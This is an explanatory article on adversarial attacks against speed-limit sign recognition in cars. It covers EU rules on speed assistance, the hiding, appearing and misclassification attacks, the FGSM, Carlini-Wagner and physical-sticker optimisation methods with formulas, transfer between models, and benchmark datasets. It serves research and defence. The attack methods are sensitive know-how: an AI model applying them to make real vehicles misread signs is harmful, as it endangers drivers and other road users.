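# Adversarial attacks on speed-limit sign recognition in driver-assistance systems

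## How a car reads a speed limit, and how a sign can mislead it

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the camera and software in a car that find and read road signs. When the sign is a speed limit, the car displays the number and, depending on the model, may also warn a driver who exceeds it, limit the car's speed, or set the cruise control to match. These are driver-assistance systems, which inform or warn the driver or partly control the car, while the driver remains responsible. The technology is now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windscreen camera for TSR.

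The software relies on neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures instead of following written rules. Someone can deliberately alter an input so that the network misreads it, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. On a road sign, the alteration may be a few stickers, a printed overlay or a patch of light. In the best-known case, a piece of tape on a 35 mph sign caused a car sold to the public, using its maker's own recognition system, to read 85 mph.

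### From the sign to the dashboard

Suppose a car approaches a 50 km/h sign at the edge of a town. Its camera sits high on the windscreen, typically around the mirror housing, and usually also serves lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, as SlashGear's *How Does Your Car Know When The Speed Limit Changes?* explains. The camera takes a stream of still images, or frames. The sign covers only a few pixels in the earliest frames, grows as the car gets closer, and then leaves the picture at the side.

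Sign recognition involves two tasks, detection and classification. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) treats them separately because attackers can target either. Detection locates the sign within the frame. Classification assigns that patch of the image to one class on a fixed list, such as "limit 50" or "no overtaking". The German collection of sign photographs that researchers use most has 43 such classes, and its images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, so a classifier may have very little detail to work with. Older software looked for the characteristic shapes and colours of signs, but research systems now use neural networks almost exclusively. Some of these networks detect and classify in a single pass, which is faster, while others work in two stages and tend to be more accurate.

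A sign may be blurred or half hidden behind a lorry in a single frame, so it makes sense for a car to combine several frames before settling on a speed limit. Researchers mostly have to infer how production cars do this. A common technique, object tracking, carries a detection forward from frame to frame, typically for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues concluded from the behaviour of cars on the road that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign for longer, until the car has passed its position. They call this spatial memorisation.

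The car may also use a satellite receiver to find its position and look up the limit for that stretch of road in a stored map. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital map as the preferred and most reliable option. It does not specify which source prevails when the camera and the map disagree, and manufacturers publish little about the rules they use.

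Before a model goes on sale in the EU, a technical service drives it past at least three different speed-limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map. On public roads, these must differ from the signs that normally stand there. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary limits, such as those at roadworks. The display must show the new limit no later than 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h. A car that always used its map's limit instead of its camera's would fail, unless it received the new limit another way, such as from data shared by other vehicles, which the rules allow. So a camera-based car must be able to act on a sign that its map does not contain. To the software, an altered sign can look just like a limit missing from the map. The maker is free to program the car to reject numbers that are implausible for the road, but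 outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does.

The system's output is the "perceived speed limit", the regulation's term for whatever limit the system has arrived at, right or wrong. What the car must do with that number is well documented, at least for Europe, because the law specifies it. The steps between the camera and that output are poorly documented. Outsiders know that there is a camera and can watch the display, but Wang and colleagues note that commercial systems are closed to the public by default and that no generally effective way of reverse-engineering them exists. It is reasonable to infer that production cars use networks much like those in the research literature, but this is not established.

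### Intelligent speed assistance and the law

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) tells the driver the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when the car exceeds it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires ISA in new cars, vans, buses and lorries. Since 6 July 2022 authorities have had to refuse approval to any new type of vehicle without it, and since 7 July 2024 they have had to refuse to register any new vehicle without it. Cars already on the road before then do not need it.

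Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) may get the speed limit from signs it observes, infrastructure signals, map data or a mixture of these, so it is not the same as traffic sign recognition (TSR). However, a camera is the obvious way to pass the test with unmapped signs. ISA must let the driver exceed the limit and switch the system off, and it comes back on each time the car starts.

Every ISA system has to display the perceived limit, at least while the car is exceeding it. The maker also chooses between a warning function and a speed control function, and this choice affects what a false reading can do. In the common form of the warning, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. If the driver does not slow down, a sound or a push or vibration from the accelerator pedal follows. This second stage comes after 6 seconds at a constant speed just over the limit, and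 after 3 seconds at 130% of the limit or more. The sound must stop within 5 seconds to avoid annoying the driver. A speed control function begins to reduce engine power within 1.5 seconds. On cars and vans it may also brake, with a deceleration of no more than 3.0 metres per second squared. The driver can override the speed control function by pressing the accelerator harder.

The European Commission's conditions for approval tests exclude signs that are partly covered or significantly damaged, including by vandalism. On a long road test, the car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance. Approval therefore shows that a car reads clean signs in fair conditions, but not how it handles signs that somebody has tampered with.

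The rules may become stricter. The European Parliament and Council have asked the Commission for an evaluation by 7 July 2027 that includes ISA's error rate in real driving. The Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, in *ЕС въвежда система, която автоматично спира колите при превишена скорост*, relayed a report that the Commission is exploring systems that would limit engine power to keep drivers from exceeding the speed limit, except briefly in an emergency. A Commission spokesperson stressed that there was no final proposal.

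### What a wrong reading can do

"The car was fooled" can mean four rather different things, and accounts of attacks often run them together.

The mildest consequence of a misread sign is a wrong icon on the display, such as 80 in a 50 zone. Whether this affects the car's speed depends on the driver, who may have seen the sign, know the road, or be relying on the display.

The next possible effect is a missing or false warning. If the car reads a 50 sign as 80, a driver doing 70 gets no warning. If it reads an 80 sign as 30, a driver doing a lawful 80 gets a flashing light and then a noise. The missing warning is more worrying for road safety, though nobody notices it. False alarms do harm more slowly, because drivers learn to switch the system off.

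A wrong reading can also change the set speed of the cruise control. Some cruise controls adopt a new limit automatically, while others propose it and wait for the driver to confirm. A higher set speed does not always make the car go faster. If the set speed rises from 50 to 80 while the car is following a slow tractor, adaptive cruise control will keep the car behind the tractor.

Only the last consequence, actual acceleration or braking, affects the car's motion, and it again depends on whether the false limit is too low or too high. An ISA speed control function can slow a car but not speed it up. If it reads 30 while the car is doing 80, it starts to intervene within 1.5 seconds. Because the law caps deceleration, slowing to 30 would take at least 4.6 seconds, during which the driver can override it and the driver behind may be surprised. For a falsely high limit to make the car go faster,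 some other function has to take its speed from the sign, the road ahead has to be clear, and the driver has to allow it. Such functions exist, though EU law does not require them. Wang and colleagues give Tesla's as an example of a system that reacts automatically to the signs it reads.

A car can also keep a wrong limit after passing the sign that caused it. Under the European Commission's rules, the system keeps the perceived limit even after the driver switches the car off and on again, unless it can normally work out the limit from other inputs such as a map. A car that relies only on its camera may therefore keep the error until it reads the next sign.

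### Three kinds of attack

A misclassification attack makes the system read one sign as another. Pavlitska and colleagues reproduce a case in which a recognition model read a 100 km/h sign as a 40. The detector located the sign correctly, but the classifier assigned it the wrong class. Some attackers try to cause any wrong reading, while others try to cause a particular one, which researchers call a targeted attack. For speed limits, the difference is large. If the system reads a 50 as "no overtaking", the old limit may stay on the display, but if it reads the 50 as 120, it gives the car a new and dangerous limit.

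In a hiding attack, the system misses a real sign. For example, a car might leave a 45 mph road, enter a school district, pass a 25 mph sign with a sticker on it, and keep displaying 45, with nothing on the dashboard to suggest an error. If the car has an up-to-date map that includes the 25 mph limit, the map may supply the correct limit. This is one reason hiding a permanent sign differs from hiding a temporary one, whose limit may not be on the map.

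An appearing attack does the reverse, making the system report a sign where a person sees none. Pavlitska and colleagues describe work in which researchers altered logos and advertisements so that a model classified them as traffic signs. A roadside poster altered this way might be read as a speed limit of 80. A well-made counterfeit sign would deceive the driver as well as the camera, and it would not need a flaw in the network to work.

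### What the attacker can reach

A digital attack changes the pixels of an image file. It can easily be run thousands of times, and it gives the attacker control that nobody has at the roadside, since on a real car he would have to intercept the image between the camera and the software. A physical attack changes the sign or its lighting before the camera photographs it, so the change has to survive printing, distance, viewing angle and weather. Many studies simulate these physical conditions on a computer, which is a harder test than a plain digital one but still not a physical test. One group in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues applied 1,000 different image transformations to its altered signs but never tested one outdoors.

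Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can calculate which changes will cause the largest errors. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs, which may include a confidence score for each class or only the final label. In practice, the attacker may see no output until they drive past a sign and look at the dashboard.

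To attack a black-box model, an attacker usually designs the sticker on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. The attacker then tries the sticker on the real target, hoping that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model. Attacks transfer because networks that learn the same task from similar pictures often share weaknesses. An early study, which Pavlitska and colleagues summarise, trained the surrogate on the target's answers to make it resemble the target, but this requires many queries. An attacker who can only test a car by driving it past signs will more likely use a publicly available model and accept that it differs from the car's. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to commercial systems and tested it.

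A high score in a white-box test shows a weakness in the tested model, but it does not show that the attack would work on a car whose model the attacker has never seen.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Its meaning depends on what counts as a trial, which can be a single frame, a sign, one drive past a sign (a lap, on a test track), or a car model. An attack that works on nine laps out of ten with one sticker and one car has a success rate of 90%, and so does an attack that works on nine car models out of ten, but the first rate provides little evidence about cars in general.

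The success rate per frame is the most misleading measure of an attack, because a car sees each sign in many frames. Suppose the software examines ten frames as the car approaches a sign, and one correct reading is enough to register the limit. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. Under the same assumptions, a poster that produces a false sign in only 10% of frames succeeds at least once in about 65% of approaches. The poster therefore succeeds more often per drive despite its much lower rate per frame. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look much alike, so the true figures will differ. Even so, the rate per drive will not generally equal the rate per frame.

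An attack can succeed at the model level, by fooling the model in single frames, without succeeding at the system level, which requires changing what the car finally displays or does. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks to account for the car's memory of signs, some fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

The success rate in their road tests also depends on what is counted. They tested hiding attacks on 30 combinations of sign type, attack method, surrogate model and vehicle model, and the attacks had any success in only two (6.67%). The papers that introduced those attacks reported an average of 51.6% on research models. Against certain functions of certain cars, an attack worked every time, so the same experiment could also be accurately reported as 100%.

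## Why small changes work, and how they are computed

The reason small changes to a sign can fool a classifier is easiest to see in a model much simpler than any used in a car.

### A linear classifier

A computer represents a 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image of a speed-limit sign as a list of 1,024 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, then adds up the products. If the classifier is trained to tell 30 signs from 80 signs, a total above zero can mean 80 and a total below zero can mean 30. The distance between the total and zero is called the margin.

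Suppose also that every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight, or darkening one with a negative weight, raises the total by 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. If the attacker does this for all 1,024 pixels, the total rises by 1.54. A 30 sign that the classifier recognised with a margin of 1 now counts as an 80, though hardly anyone would see a difference.

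Random changes of the same size do far less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.05 (one standard deviation, or √1,024 × 0.0015). The chosen pattern moves it 32 times as far. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the image and would be 128 at 128 by 128 pixels. A classifier can therefore cope well with grain and dust in its pictures and still fail on a computed pattern.

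This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In general, if an image has n pixels, the weights have average size m, and each pixel moves by ε, the score moves by εmn. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the clean digits and 99% on the altered ones. The change was a quarter of the full brightness range, much larger than in the example above, but people can still read such digits.

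With real signs, unlike in the example, the weights differ in size and a pixel that is already white cannot be made brighter. The attacker therefore loses some of the contributions, but the rest still add up.

### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because it passes the picture through many layers with a simple non-linear step between them. But for any given picture, one can calculate how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, which acts like the linear classifier's weights for small changes to that picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this holds for somewhat larger changes too, because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

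*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) provides good evidence that a network responds almost linearly to adversarial changes. As Carlini and Wagner gradually blended clean pictures into their adversarial versions, the network's raw score for the wrong class rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test pictures from each of two collections.

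*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the strict version of the linear explanation. The paper examined the small regions of input within which a network is exactly linear. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. Many small effects can still add up, because the network's error can rise steadily along a path that crosses many regions. But a linear classifier has one pattern that is the worst possible for every 30 sign, and its effect is known in advance. In a deep network, the gradient applies to one picture and changes as that picture is altered, so a single large step can fail.

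One proposed cause of networks' sensitivity to such odd patterns is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Small changes to many irrelevant concepts can then disturb the relevant one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, on toy models and on a standard image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in synthetic settings, superposition alone was enough to create the weakness, and the overlaps predicted which changes would work. It is still unknown how much superposition contributes to the weakness in sign-reading networks.

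### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into a recipe with one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, y the correct label, and θ the network's learned weights. The loss J is a number that is low when the network confidently gives the correct label and high when it does not. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each of these rates to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how much each pixel changes. The method works as in the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights.

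The method needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. It also needs the network's parameters θ, which makes it a white-box method. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer instead and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

On handwritten digits, the method made a small non-linear network misclassify 89.4% of altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, a step of 0.007 changed the label of the example picture.

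The one-step method often fails when the attacker wants a specific error. Carlini and Wagner tested it with randomly chosen target classes and allowed any step size. It reached the target for 42% of digits and only 2% of large photographs. A version that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one reached the target for 100% of digits and 99% of photographs. A network that withstands the one-step method may therefore still be easy to fool.

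### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The fast gradient sign method fixes the size of the change and accepts whatever error results. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. They wrote the search as a trade-off:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) for i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ )

The change is δ, a list with one number per pixel, and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size. The target class is t. Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. The function f measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to size, and κ (kappa) is the margin by which the attacker wants the target class's score to exceed all others.

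Suppose a network gives a 50 sign raw scores of 9 for "50", 6 for "80" and less for every other class. The attacker's target is 80, so f starts at 9 − 6 = 3. As the search alters pixels, f falls, and the two classes tie when it reaches zero. If κ is 0, f stops falling there, and a slight further disturbance can undo the result. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until "80" leads by 5. The resulting image withstands more disturbance but requires a larger change.

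If the constant c is too small, the search keeps the change small but never reaches the target. The search does reach the target when c is too large, but with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, this keeps the pixel between 0 and 1.

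The letter p determines how the size of a change is measured. L₀ counts the altered pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. A small black sticker scores low on L₀ and high on L∞, while a faint tint over the whole sign scores high on L₀ and low on L∞. None of these measures captures what people notice. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small red dot on a white background, which people notice immediately but which can have a lower L₂ score than a grey dot.

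The search takes longer than the one-step method, but in Carlini and Wagner's tests it reached the target class every time, for digits, small colour pictures and large photographs. For the photographs, changing the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one brightness step, was enough, though no printer or windscreen camera would preserve a change that small.

### From an image file to a metal sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list what stands between a computed pattern and a working sticker. Distance, angle and light vary, and the attacker controls the sign but not the trees behind it. A camera may fail to register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. Their method for road signs, Robust Physical Perturbations, deals with these obstacles by adding terms to the objective. In slightly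 simplified notation it is:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over v of J(θ, v(x + M·δ), t)

M is the mask, a grid with 1 where the attacker may alter the sign and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel erases any change outside the permitted area, including changes to the background. A mask can cover the whole face of the sign or only a few patches, which look like graffiti. Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the patches affected how well the attack worked. The constant λ sets the penalty for large changes. J is the loss for the target class t, and it is low when the network reads the sign as the attacker intends.

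Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) named this averaging over v "Expectation over Transformation" in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Each v is one way of seeing the sign, such as from the left, from far off or in dim light. At every step, the computer draws a random batch of views, calculates the loss and gradient for each, and moves δ in the direction that improves the attack on average. A pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly across the batch, so the updates move away from it. DARTS, a later method for printed traffic signs, combines this averaging with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

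Averaging works well on simulated views. Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered pictures and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network gave the target label in 96.4% of views. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and recognised it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and recognised it correctly in 10.

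Athalye and colleagues observed that fooling a model across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image. A pattern that must withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling has to be more visible than one that must withstand only rotation. This is why physical attacks on signs use bold stickers instead of the invisible noise used in early digital attacks.

One remaining weakness is that the simulated views may not match the real ones. Eykholt and colleagues criticised purely synthetic transformations for this reason and mixed in photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. The other weakness is that the objective is an average. If a car stores any sign it has read once, a hiding attack must succeed in nearly every frame of the approach, but the average scores a pattern that fails in a few consecutive frames the same as one whose failures do no harm.

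The last addition deals with colour. For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the distances to all the colours on a list that the printer can produce. A colour that exactly matches a printable one therefore adds zero to the score, while one far from all of them adds a lot. Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors among their transformations. Morgulis and colleagues, whose signs a production car later misread, restricted the pattern to greys so that it could pass for wear or sun damage on a black-and-white speed-limit sign.

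Even with these terms, the computed success rate usually overstates how well an attack would work on a real sign. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests simulated stickers and treats the model's measured accuracy under attack as a lower bound on its accuracy against physical ones, because camera noise and errors in making and placing the stickers would probably weaken the attack.

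### Why attacks transfer between models

All these methods need the gradient, so against a production car the attacker has to work on a surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what decides whether the result transfers. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the picture, and the attacker makes a change of L₂ size ε along the surrogate's gradient, then:

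rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × G × cos φ

G is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes, and φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so φ is zero and cos φ is 1. If cos φ is 0.2, the transferred change has one fifth of the white-box effect, and under this approximation the attacker needs a change five times as large for the same effect.

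A cosine of 0.2 is much higher than a random direction would typically give. In a picture with 1,024 pixels, the typical cosine between a random direction and the gradient is about 1/32, or 0.03, which is the same factor of 32 as in the linear example. So an attack on one network is far more dangerous to another than noise would be, even if the two networks are only modestly similar.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks resemble each other because those trained on the same task all end up close to the same linear classifier. To test this, they took adversarial digits made for one network and showed them to a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a very different kind of model, which responds only near examples it has learned. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis does not account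 for all of the shared mistakes. The superposition account gives a related reason for the resemblance, which is that models that learn from similar data develop similar overlaps between concepts.

Demontis and colleagues found that the choice of surrogate also matters, and that simpler surrogates usually gave attacks that transferred better. A complex surrogate has an irregular loss, with peaks and dips that depend on the particular pictures it was trained on. An attack can exploit one of these peaks or dips and fail on any other model. The team tested its theory on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, but not on road signs.

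Attackers can also make an attack more likely to transfer to another network by requiring the wrong answer to outscore the others by a larger margin, κ. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of one dataset and found that as they raised κ, the share of attacks that transferred rose steadily until nearly all did. These conditions were close to ideal for transfer, since the two networks had the same design and learned from similar images.

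### Why transfer is unreliable

A car's network may differ from the surrogate in both design and training pictures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared many image classifiers and found that attacks computed on ordinary models transferred well mainly to closely related models, such as a different size of the same network. Adversarial training hardens a model by adding altered pictures to its training set. Attacks computed on models trained this way transferred more widely, apparently because those models rely on more general features of the image. Therefore, even if attacks computed on an ordinary surrogate transfer poorly to a car's network, attacks computed on a better-chosen surrogate may still succeed.

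Even when two models share a design, an attack on one may not work on the other. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between models with the same architecture when only one had been hardened. The paper also identifies a problem with how researchers measure transfer. Many experiments allow a fairly large change, often 16 of the 255 brightness steps, and count any wrong answer as a success. A change that large may degrade the image so much that several models fail on it without sharing any particular weakness.

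Stickers on road signs are bigger and bolder, which makes it easier to mistake the effect of covering the sign for the effect of the pattern. If a car misses a sign that is one-third covered, the covering alone may be the cause. A fair test needs a control, such as plain or randomly patterned stickers of the same size in the same places. A specific wrong reading is better evidence of transfer than a missed sign, because damage alone is unlikely to turn a 50 into the exact number the attacker chose. Before trying their signs on commercial systems, Morgulis and colleagues guessed that fewer than 5% would transfer.

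### A computed pattern and an altered digit

Using a strip of tape to make a 3 look more like an 8 requires none of this mathematics. The tape that made a car read 35 as 85 was a change of this kind, which works differently from a computed one.

Computed patterns generally do not look like the digit they produce. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test with 3s and 7s, the most damaging pattern had no recognisable relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black picture and computed the smallest change that made a network classify it as each digit. People could not recognise any of the results. An earlier, weaker method had produced some legible digits, so the stronger method's results looked less like human handwriting. Their other attacks included occasional exceptions, such as turning a 7 into a 6, which took a change that people could see.

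Whether the taped 3 is an adversarial example depends on the definition. Carlini and Wagner require the altered input to be close to the original by some measure of distance. A short strip of tape meets this requirement under L₀, which counts changed pixels, because it changes few of them. But a real 3 and a real 8 may also differ by few pixels, so no distance of this kind separates harmless marks from marks that change the meaning. A more useful test is whether a person still reads the original number. If drivers see 35 with some tape on it and the car reads 85, the car has made an error that people do not make, and the sign is an adversarial example. If drivers also see 85, the car has read the sign correctly and the sign is a forgery. Some signs fall between these cases because what drivers see depends on distance, light and how long they look. Only a test with people under driving conditions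 could settle a particular case.

An attacker can alter a digit without using a surrogate model, and the change can mislead any system that recognizes the number by its shape, including older software without a neural network. A car's failure on a taped digit is therefore poor evidence that a computed pattern would transfer to that car. Likewise, a car that reads signs correctly despite every computed sticker may still misread a digit altered with a well-placed stroke.

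Defences that work against computed patterns may not work against strokes that change the number on the sign. Adversarial training gives each altered picture the label of the original. This is right for computed patterns, since the sign still shows the old number, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit test it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But if the added strokes make an 8, keeping the old label would teach the network to misread some genuine 8s. Similarly, a mathematical guarantee that the output stays constant under small changes must exclude changes that turn one number into another. Smoothing the image may blur a fine pattern but will leave a thick black stroke in place. To catch a convincing forgery, the car needs information from outside the picture of the sign, such as the limit stored in its map or the fact that a road through a town is unlikely to allow 85.

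## Experiments on stored images of signs

The cheapest way to test an attack is on existing photographs. Researchers train a network on part of a public collection of sign pictures, digitally alter other pictures and count how many the network misclassifies. The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues tabulates 19 attack papers, 14 of which used GTSRB, a German collection, or LISA, an American one. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on what those two collections contain and on which networks researchers trained with them.

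### The main collections

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains pictures of signs cut from about ten hours of video, filmed during daytime driving in 2010 (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It has 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken at different points as the car approached. About a third of the pictures show speed limits, in eight classes: 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. A network trained only on GTSRB has no class for 40 or 130 km/h, so no attack on the picture can make it output those limits.

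UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* is smaller and less uniform. It mixes colour and greyscale frames, and has far more pictures of some signs than of others. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports 1,821 pictures of stop signs and two of 55 mph signs. Attack researchers usually keep only the 16 most common sign types, which leaves about 6,800 pictures. These types include the 30, 35 and 45 mph limits, but not the rarer limits.

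The Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs (ARTS) consists of whole road scenes from Vermont. Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues expanded it in *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021) to help computers map the positions of signs. The camera car stored about one frame per second, or one every 8 metres, which is much sparser than the video a driver-assistance system uses. Like GTSRB, the Chinese collection TSRD contains cropped pictures, but it averages only about 106 per class. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) used TSRD for an attack described below.

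| Collection | Country | Size | Sign classes | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 cropped pictures | 43 | signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels |
| LISA | United States | 7,855 signs in 6,610 frames | 47 | signs from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 pixels |
| ARTS, version 2 | United States | 47,589 signs in 25,544 frames | 199 | frames of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels |
| TSRD | China | 6,164 cropped pictures | 58 | varies |

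None of the 19 attacks in the survey used ARTS or TSRD. A newer collection, TS-1M, has 454 classes and draws on earlier datasets and other public sources. According to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it merges signs with the same meaning but keeps each speed limit as a separate class. This should make it more useful for studying errors in which one limit is mistaken for another, which the older collections cover unevenly.

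### Confusion between limits without an attack

Attributing a wrong reading to an attack requires knowing how often the network misreads unaltered signs. Stallkamp and colleagues reported the results of a competition on GTSRB's 12,630 test pictures, with separate figures for speed limits. The winner, a committee of neural networks that pooled their answers, read 99.47% of the speed limits correctly, making roughly 22 errors in about 4,200 pictures. A single network, the predecessor of one that attack researchers still use, scored 98.61%, and a simple linear classifier scored 95.37%.

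People did worse than the winning committee. The best human volunteer read 98.32% of the speed limits correctly, and more than 70% of that person's errors on the whole test were on speed limits. The same volunteer made no mistakes on the blue mandatory signs, such as arrows, or on pictures larger than 45 pixels, but digits are hard to tell apart when a sign is only 20 or 30 pixels across. This complicates the usual definition of an adversarial example, because people sometimes misread the limit on the smallest pictures in GTSRB before anyone has altered them.

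When the methods misread a speed limit, they mostly took it for another speed limit, matching the round shape and red border but not the number. Stallkamp and colleagues show this in shaded confusion matrices, but their text does not name which limits were most often confused. They also scored every error alike, although a 50 read as 60 is a much smaller problem for a driver than a 50 read as 120. Attack studies mostly adopted this scoring, so even a large experiment may reveal little about which false limits a car would display.

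### The customary test networks

Eykholt and colleagues, who developed the sticker method described earlier, tested it on two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. They published both, and later researchers reused them to make their results comparable. But each network used a different image collection, so nobody could tell whether a high success rate came from the attack, the network or the images.

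Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, separated these factors. They trained eight network designs on both GTSRB and the 16-class version of LISA. Three were common in sign research: LISA-CNN (0.7 million parameters), GTSRB-CNN (16.6 million) and CNN-STN, which has an extra stage that straightens the image before classifying it. The other five were general object-recognition designs: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. All eight correctly classified at least 99.2% of unaltered LISA signs and 96% of unaltered GTSRB signs.

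The team then computed two white-box attacks against each network, one on a stop sign and one on a 30 sign. The inconspicuous version kept the change small and grey, like dirt or graffiti, while the visible version dropped most of these restrictions. In one test, the goal was to make networks trained on LISA classify a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The inconspicuous version caused GTSRB-CNN to do so with 80% confidence and CNN-STN with 89%. It also worked on three generic networks, but with lower confidence, at 31% for ResNet18, 35% for DenseNet and 47% for EfficientNet. Neither version worked on MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool overall.

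Accuracy on clean signs did not predict how well a network resisted the attacks. CNN-STN had the highest accuracy on GTSRB and tied for the highest on LISA, yet the attacks fooled it. ShuffleNetV2 had the lowest accuracy on both datasets. Size does not explain the difference either, since GTSRB-CNN was the largest of the eight networks.

The researchers also printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. They did this only for the three customary designs. The success rates, which appear to count video frames, varied enormously with the training pictures:

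| Network design | Trained on LISA: inconspicuous / visible | Trained on GTSRB: inconspicuous / visible |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% / 100% | 1.7% / 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% / 61.0% | 2.7% / 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The LISA-CNN design failed in every trial when trained on LISA, but almost always withstood the inconspicuous attack when trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that networks trained on LISA are weaker because the dataset is small. If so, a success rate near 100% on LISA-CNN is due as much to the dataset as to the attack. A rate that high also leaves no room to show that one attack is better than another.

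Earlier success rates on these networks are therefore valid for those networks but are a poor estimate for others, and probably too high for many. The comparison cannot show how much lower the rates should be, because for the digital attacks it gives only one predicted class and one confidence for each combination, not a rate over many signs. The team also used the same attack settings for every network, and an attacker who tuned them to ResNet18 might do better against it. The generic designs have less of an advantage when the attacker does not try to hide the change. Under the visible attack, ResNet18 and DenseNet classified the stop sign as 45 with about 90% confidence.

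### An attack on the edge of the sign

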